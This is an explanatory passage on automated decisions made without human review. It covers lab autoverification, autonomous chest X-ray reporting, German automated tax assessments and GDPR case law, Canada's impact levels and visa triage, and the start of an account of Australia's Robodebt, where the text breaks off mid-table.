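CVa is the analyser's own variation and CVi is the variation within one person, both in per cent. Rimac and colleagues give a CVi of 3.9 for potassium. If the analyser varies by 1.5 per cent, the limit on the change between two results is about 12 per cent. A fall from 3.4 to 3.2 mmol/L is within the limit and passes, but a fall from 4.1 to 3.2 is 22 per cent and stops automatic release. The larger fall could mean the patient is losing potassium or fluid from a drip diluted the sample.

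The delta check is much worse at detecting blood from the wrong person. Potassium varies almost as much within one person (3.9 per cent) as between people (5.3 per cent), so another person's result often looks plausible. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is a better test for swapped samples because it varies by 4.4 per cent within a person and 16.2 per cent between people.

A held result goes to a member of the laboratory staff, who may repeat the test, look at earlier results, phone the ward or ask for a new blood sample.

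### Testing the rules and switching them off

Rimac and colleagues divide testing into two phases. In the first, staff enter invented results just below, at and just above every limit, along with absurd ages, missing values and error codes. They must make sure no real results go out during this phase. In the second, they compare the software's decisions on each test with people's decisions. The team must look closely at any result that the software would release and a person would not, and change the rules if necessary.

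The laboratory manager then approves the system. The team should check it again after any change to the rules or the analysis, and at least once a year at first. CLSI's 2006 guideline also covers software updates and periodic revalidation. In the United States, the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, began requiring them in 2021 to keep a record of their current rules. According to *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update* (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021), the record must be detailed enough to use if the system fails.

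Laboratories can also buy ready-made rules. Marquardt and colleagues warn that local differences in equipment and patients can make these rules ineffective and even dangerous. CLSI reaffirmed the Marquardt guideline without changes in June 2025.

ISO 15189 requires a procedure for quickly suspending automatic release, but lets each laboratory decide who may use it. The laboratory must also specify who can authorise work to resume after a fault. Rimac and colleagues recommend that software also block automatic release when a quality control fails.

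Suspension doesn't recall results that have already gone out. Under ISO 15189, the laboratory must send a correction as an additional report, mark it as revised and make sure the user knows about it.

### How many results go out unread

Marquardt and colleagues consider a release rate of 50 per cent acceptable and think that more than 95 per cent may be possible. Actual rates depend heavily on what the laboratory counts. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (2026), the software released 71.1 per cent of individual tests but only 21 per cent of tubes. One tube usually supplies several tests, and staff remain involved if even one is held. If each test passed independently 71 per cent of the time, a tube with four or five tests would pass in full about 18 to 25 per cent of the time.

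Release rates measure the work saved, and a laboratory could raise its rate by loosening the limits. To assess safety, it has to check what it released. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial run in which the software passed 4,540 of 5,913 specimens. Two senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of those and found none that the software should have held. The true error rate could still be about 2 per cent, by the zero-error calculation used for Utah's pilots. The laboratory then went live and released 43,224 specimens in three months. At a 2 per cent error rate, more than 800 of those should have been held.

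### Machine learning in place of fixed rules

Fixed rules also hold back many results that need no review. In *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026) tested whether a trained model could do better, using 63,201 blood counts from 2024 at a hospital in southern Thailand. They classed 31 per cent as needing review, mostly because the analyser's count of the types of white cell differed too much from a manual count. They trained models on four-fifths of the blood counts and tested them on the other 12,641. The best model, XGBoost, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

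The study reports percentages, which work out roughly as follows for the test set:

| Method | Counts released | Released but needing review | Share of released counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's fixed rules | 4,410 (35%) | 430 | 9.8% |
| XGBoost, stricter setting | 6,120 (48%) | 100 | 1.6% |
| XGBoost, looser setting | 7,310 (58%) | 190 | 2.7% |

On these figures, the stricter model released more counts than the rules and made less than a quarter as many mistakes. However, the rules were a weak baseline, and the tests used old data from one hospital. The model caught almost exactly the intended 95 or 97.5 per cent of counts needing review, so the researchers may have chosen its settings on the same test data, which would make its results look slightly better than they should. The totals also give equal weight to a slightly wrong white-cell count and to missed blasts, which are immature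 cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. A laboratory would want to know separately how often the model misses blasts, which appeared in 358 of the 63,201 counts.

A review of AI in clinical chemistry, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), describes a model built from 6,382 reports with 38 measurements each. In a double-blind test in the laboratory, it passed 88.14 per cent of reports. Interpreting this high release rate also requires knowing how many of the passed reports were bad.

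A learned model is also harder to validate in the usual way. A technologist can test a fixed limit of 3.0 by entering 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, but in a model that combines dozens of variables, the value at which it holds one result may depend on all the others. The staff responsible for releases would probably also find the model harder to understand, and ISO 15189 requires them to understand it. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol add that such a model needs continuous monitoring, because it can become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

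### Chest X-rays that only software reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, applies a similar filter to chest X-rays of adults. It picks out the images most likely to be free of abnormalities and writes reports on them without a radiologist, according to *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* in the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie. All the others go to a radiologist, with possible findings marked on the image. Sectra's *Oxipit* dates ChestLink's European certification to 2022 and calls it the first of its class for autonomous chest X-ray analysis. Sectra, an imaging software company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

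A hospital can introduce such a system in stages. It can run the software on old X-rays and compare the output with the existing reports, then have radiologists confirm each "normal" report, and only then let the software sign alone. That would take the software from no write authority to rung 3 and then to rung 6 or 7. The seller, Sectra, recommends the last step in *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, which describes the autonomous version as suitable for sites that already run a "semi-autonomous workflow" and are ready to go further.

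A Danish group led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports that ChestLink could have removed up to 28 per cent of the normal X-rays from radiologists' workload, and that Plesner's group found no major mistakes by it. A larger British study compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing clinical reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the researchers sorted the reports with language software, and in 37,048 of them the clinicians had judged the X-ray normal. As in Doctronic's pilot, an error that both the clinician and ChestLink made would count as agreement.

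Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, draw on several studies. With settings chosen for autonomous use, AI systems caught more than 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28 to 67 per cent of the normal ones as normal. What this means for a hospital depends on its patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) puts the share of abnormal chest X-rays at 1 to 20 per cent, while in the British study more than half of the reports were not classed as normal. Assuming that the software catches exactly 99 per cent, 1,000 X-rays would divide like this:

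| | Screening, 10% abnormal | Hospital, 55% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays reported by software | 252 to 603 | 126 to 302 |
| Abnormal X-rays wrongly reported as normal | 1 | 5 or 6 |
| Share of the software's reports that are wrong | 0.2 to 0.4% | 1.8 to 4.2% |

The same software would therefore save less work and make more mistakes in the hospital. A screening clinic is the better place to start.

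### Where autonomous reporting is in use

The clearest example of routine use is in Lithuania. Oxipit's *Knowledge hub* reported in June 2025 that Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic that takes over 2,700 chest X-rays a month, lets the software report up to 80 per cent of its "routine, healthy" ones. This figure comes from the software's maker and is well above the 28 to 67 per cent in the studies. The clinic's patients may be healthier, or "routine, healthy" may exclude some X-rays that the studies counted as normal. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has adopted ChestLink too, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, but its radiologists may still read every report before it is released.

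European certification allows Oxipit to sell the product, and Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* lists 32 markets where hospitals could deploy it. National law can still require a person's signature, as it does in Britain. Nash and colleagues explain that its medical radiation regulations require a human operator to sign the final report, so autonomous reporting is illegal there. X-ray reports are therefore still rarely released without a human reader, although this is routine for laboratory results in many countries.

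### Completing only the clear cases

Both systems use what could be called one-sided automation, in which the software completes only the clear cases and passes the rest to a person. Tax offices use risk filters in a similar way. ChestLink can sign off an X-ray as normal but can't sign off a diagnosis of cancer, so its harmful mistakes are mostly false reassurance. A hospital can make these mistakes rarer by setting a stricter threshold. Radiologists then read more normal X-rays, but they would have had to read those without ChestLink.

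Letting software act without human review works best when the task is narrow and someone can measure the right answer. Autoverification fits both conditions well. The software doesn't choose a treatment or even produce the potassium value. If anyone doubts the value, the laboratory can run the sample again on another instrument, a check that isn't possible for a prescription renewal.

Chest X-rays fall between the two. The task is narrow, but Nash and colleagues point out that doctors have no agreed definition of "normal". An X-ray that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease would be worrying in a young adult, and some changes are expected after an operation. One study separated "normal" X-rays from "unremarkable" ones with minor findings. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to settle on a definition before hospitals use such software, and manufacturers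 to disclose the definition they trained it on. Until then, two products with the same reported accuracy may have been measured against different definitions of "normal".

### Radiologists' objections and the replies

The software may miss rare findings, or do worse for patients who were scarce in its training data. The studies can't easily rule this out. A disease that appears on one chest X-ray in a thousand would turn up once or twice among the 1,529 Danish patients, and only about 83 times in the British study. Nash and colleagues mention evidence of lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities and want prospective tests in every population for which a hospital would use the software. They also note that radiologists make errors, and suggest that the software should have to meet the professional standard for people. That seems a fair standard for average performance, but software could meet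 it while repeatedly missing one disease that radiologists catch.

A report is also supposed to take account of why the doctor asked for the X-ray. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that looks only at the image won't recommend one. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the patient's doctor could ask a radiologist to look again. This helps if the doctor knows that software wrote the report, so they want such reports labelled. (By contrast, Rimac and colleagues don't think that laboratory reports need to mention autoverification, as long as the laboratory's own system records it.)

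It is not yet clear who should be liable for a report that no one has read. The instructions for radiology AI usually make the health professional who uses it responsible for the decision, which is hard to apply when no professional has seen the image. Some would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital. Nash and colleagues call for an agreement on this and expect the courts to decide whatever it leaves open. A hospital therefore has good reason to settle liability in its contract with the manufacturer before the first unread report goes out.

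Patients may object as well. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5 per cent supported autonomous AI. Data protection law may entitle patients to refuse a purely automated decision, so a hospital would have to keep a radiologist available for those who do.

The strongest argument for releasing X-ray reports without a human reader is the shortage of radiologists. Britain has 30 per cent fewer than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Without software, those patients face a long wait, during which a tumour can grow. Radiologists who read fewer normal X-rays would have more time for the abnormal ones.

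But they would also lose feedback. Hospitals now check quality by comparing radiologists' reports, which they can't do for X-rays that no radiologist has read. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the software's normal X-rays, because staff report too few medical device incidents for a hospital to rely on complaints. The selection would have to be large. Suppose the software reports 1,500 X-rays a month by itself and misses something in 0.4 per cent of them. If radiologists read 5 per cent, or 75 a month, they would find about four misses in a year. If the software's miss rate doubled, they would find about seven, which could still be chance.

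Radiologists also need to see normal X-rays to maintain their own judgement. Someone who sees only difficult cases may tire faster and become less sure of what normal looks like. Trainees have to learn to call an X-ray normal, which some consider harder than spotting a disease. Nash and colleagues propose mixed worklists, more breaks, and teaching lists of normal cases, with trainees writing second reports on X-rays that the software has cleared as normal. These second reports could be used for both audit and training, but each one takes up some of the time that the software saved.

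## Official decisions made wholly by machine in Germany and Canada

German and Canadian law both set a ceiling, or highest permitted level of autonomy, for official decisions such as tax bills, permits and visas. Like the British rule that a person must sign every X-ray report, these ceilings apply however accurate the software becomes. In Utah, by contrast, Legion's system can be supervised less closely if it agrees with physicians often enough.

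Germany has allowed fully automated tax assessments since 1 January 2017, when its Taxation Modernization Act came into force, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the reform. The legislature made parallel changes to the codes for social benefits and for general administration, but the conditions differ:

| Law | What a machine may decide alone | Condition |
|---|---|---|
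| Fiscal Code, section 155(4) | Tax assessments, and credits for tax already paid | Nothing about the case calls for an official |
| Social Code, Book X, section 31a | Decisions on social benefits | Nothing about the case calls for an official |
| Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Most other official decisions | A further law permits it, and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement |

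Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces Section 35a, which is a single sentence. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, such as whether to order the demolition of a shed built without permission. It has a margin of judgement when it applies a vague standard and the courts only partly review the result, as when it grades an oral examination.

In Germany, the café that wanted tables on the pavement would usually need a discretionary permit. Under section 35a, the city's agent could prepare the permit but not issue it, even if all its past pavement measurements had been correct.

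*Germany*, a legal study by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), lists the few uses outside tax, which include vehicle registration and notices of the fee that households pay for public broadcasting. The broadcasting rule, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, gives broadcasters the permission that section 35a requires and, like that section, excludes decisions involving discretion or a margin of judgement.

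Most German states have copied section 35a into their own law (Guckelberger 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*), but Bavaria has not. Its Digital Act of 2022 does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation. The act requires regular checks that the algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and the authority must offer advice and hearings with a person. A café in Munich might therefore get its permit from a machine when one in Hamburg could not.

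### One tax return, from the payslip to the objection

Suppose a nurse in Stuttgart files her income tax return online. The rules below, except those on objections, come from the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany*, an English translation of the law as it stood in 2017. The rules on objections are in later sections of the same code.

By the end of February, an employer sends the tax office an employee's wages for the previous year, and it must tell her what it sent. The figures count as her own statements unless she contradicts them in her tax return, so if she overlooks an employer's mistake, the wrong figure counts as her statement.

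The tax return must contain a field where the taxpayer can explain why an official should look at her case. If she uses it, an official has to process the return. This lets her escalate her own case, much as a Doctronic patient has the right to ask for a physician.

A risk management system then determines whether the return needs further investigation. Section 88(5) sets four minimum requirements. The system must select enough returns at random for officials to review in full, and officials must examine every return that the system flags. Officials must also be able to select returns for review themselves, and the authorities must regularly check that the system works as intended.

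If nothing stops a tax return during processing, the software calculates the tax, and the decision is complete when processing ends. The tax office normally lets the taxpayer comment before changing her return to her disadvantage. It may skip this step when it uses automated systems, so she may first learn of a rejected deduction from the tax notice. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think a similar exception in the general administrative procedure code should be revised because the technology that once made hearings impractical has improved.

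**The notice.** It must state the type and amount of tax, who owes it, and how, where and by when she can challenge it.

The taxpayer has one month to object. Objecting is free, and the tax office must then re-examine the whole case. The office may raise the tax, but it must warn her first, and she can withdraw the objection to prevent the increase. While the objection is pending, she normally has to pay the assessed amount unless the office grants a suspension.

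The nurse's assessment is on rung 7 because nobody has to look at it afterwards unless she objects. Unlike the sampling on rung 6, the random selection happens before the assessment. If the nurse's return is selected, an official takes it over and corrects any mistake before she receives a bill.

Section 155(4) lets the software make, correct, withdraw, cancel and amend tax assessments. The software may also attach conditions to an assessment if they follow a general instruction from a finance ministry. In that case, the ministry has already exercised the discretion in a single decision for thousands of taxpayers, and the software only applies it.

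The law sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define a "sufficient" random sample. The authorities also keep the details of the filter secret where publication could endanger lawful taxation. This secrecy is reasonable, because a taxpayer who knew that the filter ignored expenses below €1,000 could falsely claim €999. But the size of the random sample strongly affects the chance of finding a fault. Suppose a fault affects one in every 1,000 of the 750,000 returns that would otherwise pass. Officials who draw 1 per cent at random are almost certain to pick at least one affected return, but the chance falls to about 53 per cent if they draw 0.1 per cent. Publishing the sampling rate would help outsiders judge the system without giving tax evaders much useful information.

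The filter may also protect the treasury better than it protects the nurse. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, its purpose is to prevent tax evasion by detecting risky cases. But the tax office must also investigate facts in the taxpayer's favour, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, point out. A filter designed to catch people who claim too much may not flag a return in which the nurse forgot to claim her commuting costs.

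### How many returns pass without an official

Every year the German states report the share of income tax cases that no official handled. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a government answer to questions from members of parliament, gives the national figures. Ministerium für Finanzen Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025) gives figures for Baden-Württemberg, the nurse's state, and Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) gives the state's figures for 2025.

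| Year | Germany | Baden-Württemberg |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.9% | 12.6% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 12.9% |
| 2024 | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| 2025 | – | 18% |

Eight years after the law changed, German officials still handled about five in six income tax cases. Taxpayers filed 81.1 per cent of income tax returns electronically in 2024, so paper isn't the main obstacle to automation. The published figures don't separate cases flagged by the filter from those that officials or taxpayers sent for manual processing, so it's unclear whether the filter is too cautious or the tax law too complicated.

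Automation hasn't reduced the officials' caseload either. Baden-Württemberg completed about 4.12 million income tax cases in 2022 and 4.69 million in 2024. If the percentages apply to these totals, the number of cases handled by machine grew by about 230,000 and the number handled by officials by about 340,000. The average processing time fell from 62 to 50 days over the same period, but the figures don't show how much of that automation caused.

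The share will probably rise. In July 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Elster"-App* (2026) reported on a new app that fills in a whole return from data the tax office already holds, which the taxpayer can then check and send with one click. The app is open at first to single, childless employees and pensioners, whose returns are presumably the easiest to assess automatically. It also makes it easier for taxpayers to submit a return without reading it and so miss an employer's mistake.

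None of these assessments in Baden-Württemberg involves AI. Opposition members of the state parliament asked about it after the finance minister reportedly said that AI systems processed 18 per cent of returns. His ministry replied that the figure referred to cases that the risk management system had cleared, and that tax offices used AI only for research, summaries and translations without personal data. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer likewise describe the algorithms in German official decisions as mostly deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result by traceable steps. Section 155(4) itself doesn't require deterministic algorithms. A tax authority could replace the rules with a learned model without new permission from parliament, although data protection and AI laws would still apply.

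### Why discretion is an imperfect test

Section 35a rests on the assumption that a machine can handle a decision if the law leaves the official no choice. One objection that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report is that some decisions without discretion still need judgement. For example, a law may require an authority to refuse an application if there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. The authority then has no choice about the outcome, and a court can fully review its interpretation of the law, but someone still has to weigh the interests. A legislature could let a machine do this under the wording of section 35a.

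An authority may have discretion on paper but use it the same way every time because internal guidelines tell its staff what to do. In other cases, the facts leave it only one lawful choice. Some German scholars would allow automation in both situations, since the official has nothing left to decide. This is sensible for a fixed guideline, but a person is still needed to notice the unusual case in which the authority should depart from it. The general code partly provides for this by requiring the authority to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated process would not pick up.

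The penalty for breaking the rule is weak. If an authority automates a decision without the necessary law, the decision is unlawful but usually remains valid until someone challenges it. Scholars regard the breach as a procedural error, which may have no consequence if the outcome would clearly have been the same. The breach is more serious when a machine makes a decision that needed discretion, because the decision's content is defective as well as its form, and a court might treat it as void.

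Parliament can also allow more automation in a particular field by passing an ordinary law. Section 35a therefore restrains authorities more than legislators, for whom it is mainly a warning. An authority that wants to automate a new kind of decision has to persuade parliament, which must then defend that choice in public. A high accuracy score might help persuade parliament but wouldn't be enough by itself.

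An authority can avoid section 35a by having an official approve the machine's proposal, because German law puts few restrictions on software that only assists. This gives the authority a reason to keep a person in the process even when that person adds nothing.

### When an official's approval may not count

European data protection law makes that option less secure. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. German tax offices rely on the last exception, so they don't need the nurse's consent. Baden-Württemberg's finance ministry informs taxpayers through general notices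 on the tax offices' websites.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2018, a decision can still be "solely" automated when the process includes a human step. Human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, so a routine sign-off isn't enough.

The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit rating agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank made the decisions and SCHUFA made none.

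The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap. SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it only supplied a number, and the bank, which made the decision, couldn't explain how that number was calculated.

A benefits office that stages machine-drafted refusals for an official to release is on rung 3 of the ladder. If the official releases 400 in an eight-hour day, each one gets 72 seconds, which is hardly enough to read the file. Under the Court's reasoning, the machine's draft may be the real decision, in which case the office would need a law that authorises automated refusals. The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle the matter for software and an official in the same office, but it makes relying on a nominal approval risky.

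The level of autonomy would then depend on how the official behaves as well as how the software works. Two offices could buy the same program, and only one of them might be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite the objection that this weakens legal protection. It is easy to establish whether a person took part, but it may be hard to prove how a score influenced that person. A bank that refuses 95 per cent of applicants with poor scores may be following the score blindly, or may have looked at each file and found the score right.

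This is a serious difficulty, but the old test was easy to apply mainly because it was easy to evade. An office can also collect evidence that officials actually review cases by recording how long they spend on each one and which documents they open.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's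 interest in an explanation. A statute separately protects the secrecy of Germany's tax filter, so the ruling doesn't automatically require its disclosure.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. Its draft would let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. This would matter more to banks than to tax offices, which already have statutory permission.

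### Canada's four impact levels

Canada limits a system's autonomy according to the harm its decisions could do. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and revised in June 2025, binds most federal departments. Unlike Germany's section 35a, it also covers systems that only assist an official, so a department can't avoid it by adding an approval step.

| Level | Expected effect on people, communities or the environment | Who may make the final decision |
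|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

A system can therefore go up to rung 7 at Levels I and II, though the department must monitor results, and up to rung 3 at Levels III and IV. A department can't move a Level III system to rung 5 by proving that it is accurate.

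To find the level, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using the system. Some questions add points for risk, for example if the people affected are vulnerable, the effects are hard to reverse, the algorithm is difficult to explain or the data are sensitive. Others give credit for precautions such as testing for bias, consulting experts and providing a way to appeal. A risk score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available credit for precautions, its risk score falls by 15 per cent.

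This deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision. A system with a risk score of 58 per cent is at Level III. With enough precautions, its score falls to 0.85 × 58, or about 49 per cent, which is Level II, and the system may then decide alone. Canada's limit on automated decisions is therefore less fixed than it appears in the table. The precautions may well make the system safer, but most of them don't make a wrong decision less harmful to the person who receives it.

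The score adds points for the gravity of the decision to points for features of the project and its technology, so a simple program that makes a grave decision could score lower than a complicated one that makes a modest decision. The department also answers the questions itself. It has to publish its assessment, so outsiders can dispute the answers, but usually only after it has built the system. A stricter design would require a human decision after any of a few answers, such as "the effects are irreversible", regardless of the total.

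### Visa applications that a program may approve but not refuse

Canada's immigration department uses an automated system to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. It first used the system in 2018 for online applications from China and India, and extended it to all countries in January 2022. The department assessed the system at Level II.

A visitor has to pass two tests. To be eligible, the applicant must have a genuine reason for the trip, enough money, and a likelihood of going home afterwards. To be admissible, the applicant must not be barred for reasons such as a criminal record or a threat to security. The program deals only with eligibility:

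1. It compares the application with rules that the department derived from past decisions, partly by machine learning, and that experienced officers reviewed.
2. If the application falls into the most routine group, the program records a positive finding on eligibility without an officer's assessment.
3. It sends every other application to an officer, who assesses eligibility from the beginning. The program doesn't recommend a refusal.
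4. An officer checks the admissibility of all applicants and makes the final decision on the visa.

The eligibility finding takes effect without prior approval, but an officer must decide before the visa is issued. One application can therefore be above rung 3 for eligibility and on rung 3 for the visa decision. How meaningful the officer's step is depends on whether the officer would reopen eligibility after seeing something odd in a routine file.

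The department itself chose to ban automated refusals. The directive would let a Level II system refuse visas, and Canada's immigration statute allows automated decisions in general terms. The department could therefore change this limit more easily than a German authority could avoid section 35a.

When the department extended the system in 2022, it reported that the system had helped to assess more than 500,000 applications from China and India, and that eligibility in routine cases was determined 87 per cent faster. An 87 per cent cut in time would shorten a 15-minute assessment to about two minutes. These figures don't show how often the system approves someone whom an officer would have refused, or how applicants outside the routine group fare.

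Before the national rollout, Petra Molnar and Lex Gill warned in *Bots at the Gate* (2018), a University of Toronto report, that software trained on past immigration decisions could reproduce the discrimination in them. They pointed out that applicants abroad often have little means of challenging a decision, and wanted the government to freeze new systems until it had binding standards. The directive, issued a year later, met part of this demand, but its questionnaire can't establish whether past officers treated applicants from a particular country fairly.

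A program that never refuses anyone can still cause unequal refusals. Suppose that two countries each send 100 applicants who all deserve a visa, and that officers wrongly refuse one in ten of those they assess. The program clears 60 applicants from the first country and 20 from the second:

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the program | 60 | 20 |
| Assessed by an officer | 40 | 80 |
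| Wrongly refused | 4 | 8 |

Applicants from the second country wait longer and are twice as likely to be wrongly refused, although a person made every refusal. These numbers are invented, but the department could calculate the real ones by sending a random sample of routine applications to officers who don't know how the program sorted them. It should then publish approval rates by country for both groups.

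The department argues that officers would have made the same mistakes without the program, and more slowly. This is probably true of the total number of mistakes. In the example, each country would have had ten wrong refusals without the program, so applicants from both are better off. Whether it is fair for one country to get most of the benefit depends on whether applications from that country are easier to approve for good reasons.

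Canadian courts have been more willing than the EU Court to treat the officer as the decision-maker. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged a work permit refusal because an officer had used Chinook, a different departmental tool that displays applications in a spreadsheet. The Federal Court found that an officer, not the software, had made the decision, and asked whether it was reasonable on the record. Under the SCHUFA test, the court would next have asked how strongly the officer relied on the software's output.

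### Discretion, impact or a favourable outcome

The German and Canadian ceilings would treat the same decisions quite differently. The table applies each test by itself to four invented cases, setting aside the particular laws that would govern them:

| Decision | No discretion | Low impact | Favourable only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax bill of €40,000, calculated by fixed rules | Machine | Person | Person |
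| A refusal of a €20 refund because the form came a day late | Machine | Machine | Person |
| A hardship grant of €100 at the official's discretion | Person | Machine | Machine |
| A residence permit for a family, granted after weighing their circumstances | Person | Person | Machine |

Discretion is the easiest of these tests to apply in advance, because a lawyer can usually find it in the wording of the statute. The test also protects judgments that can't be checked for accuracy, because a discretionary decision may have several lawful answers and no single correct one. But it doesn't account for how serious a decision's consequences are. A fixed rule can take away a family's income, and a mistake in coding that rule will affect everyone the program applies it to.

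Impact is closer to what people care about, and it is the only one of the three that reflects how hard a wrong decision is to undo. But someone has to estimate it, and departments have an interest in a low score. A questionnaire also gives the whole system one level, even though the same €300 tax demand may be a nuisance to one person and cause another to miss a rent payment.

Letting machines make only favourable decisions protects applicants from automated refusals, and would have kept Australia's Robodebt scheme from raising its unlawful debts automatically. This rule resembles the one-sided automation of laboratories and X-ray departments. But a decision that favours the applicant may harm someone else, or even the applicant. Doctronic's prescription renewals, for example, give patients the drug they asked for, though some of them should no longer be taking it.

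How an error comes to light also depends on whether the decision favours the person it affects. The nurse has a reason to object if her tax bill is too high, provided she notices. If it is too low, she will probably keep quiet, as will a visitor who received a visa by mistake. A right of objection is therefore a poor check on a system that is only allowed to approve applications, and officials have to review a random sample of its decisions to find the errors.

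## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

The right to object worked badly in Australia and Michigan, although it ought to work better against unfavourable decisions. Both governments let software record debts against people who had claimed benefits, withdrew most of the human checking, and left the recipients to find the mistakes. The software followed fixed rules and used no modern AI. Germany's tax offices also automate decisions using fixed rules, as a statute permits, but the main rule in Australia's Robodebt system broke the law it was supposed to apply.

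Robodebt is the common name for a scheme at Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through a programme called Centrelink. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Government Technology reports that Michigan's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015.

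### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Tax office records are authoritative for a year's income, but they normally don't show when in the year the person earned it. Robodebt compared the annual tax figure with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink. If the two differed and the person didn't supply fortnightly earnings, Centrelink spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights.

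Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims a benefit from January to June. She correctly declares no earnings for those six months. Her income for the tax year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Each fortnight from January to June | What happened | What averaging assumes |
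|---|---|---|
| Her income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

A 10 per cent recovery fee, which the system could add automatically, would bring the bill to A$6,435.

The software spread income over the dates of employment that the employer had given the tax office, so the false debt arises only if the employer reported a full year, as some did. Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Glenn's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), describes a Ms H who left a job in November 2010. The tax data showed her working there for the whole tax year, and she received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. Centrelink's files showed that it had contacted the employer in December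 2010 and confirmed that she had left. In January 2017 a manual reassessment reduced the debt to zero.

Correct dates don't help people with irregular earnings. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. He confirmed the tax figure online because the annual total was right. Centrelink then raised a debt of A$3,777.43, which it later cancelled. Irregular earnings were common. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford reports in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that over 90 per cent of the people in his analysis had fortnights more than A$100 away from their average income.

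Averaging can also hide a real debt. If someone on benefit all year earned A$1,300 in each of two fortnights and didn't report it, they would owe A$1,100 under the simplified rules above. Their income would average A$100 a fortnight, so the software would find no debt.

### What compliance officers stopped doing

The department had compared tax and benefit data for years before Robodebt. It found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and its officers investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest. Glenn traces how the work changed:

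| Step | Before July 2015 | July 2015 to June 2016 | From July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
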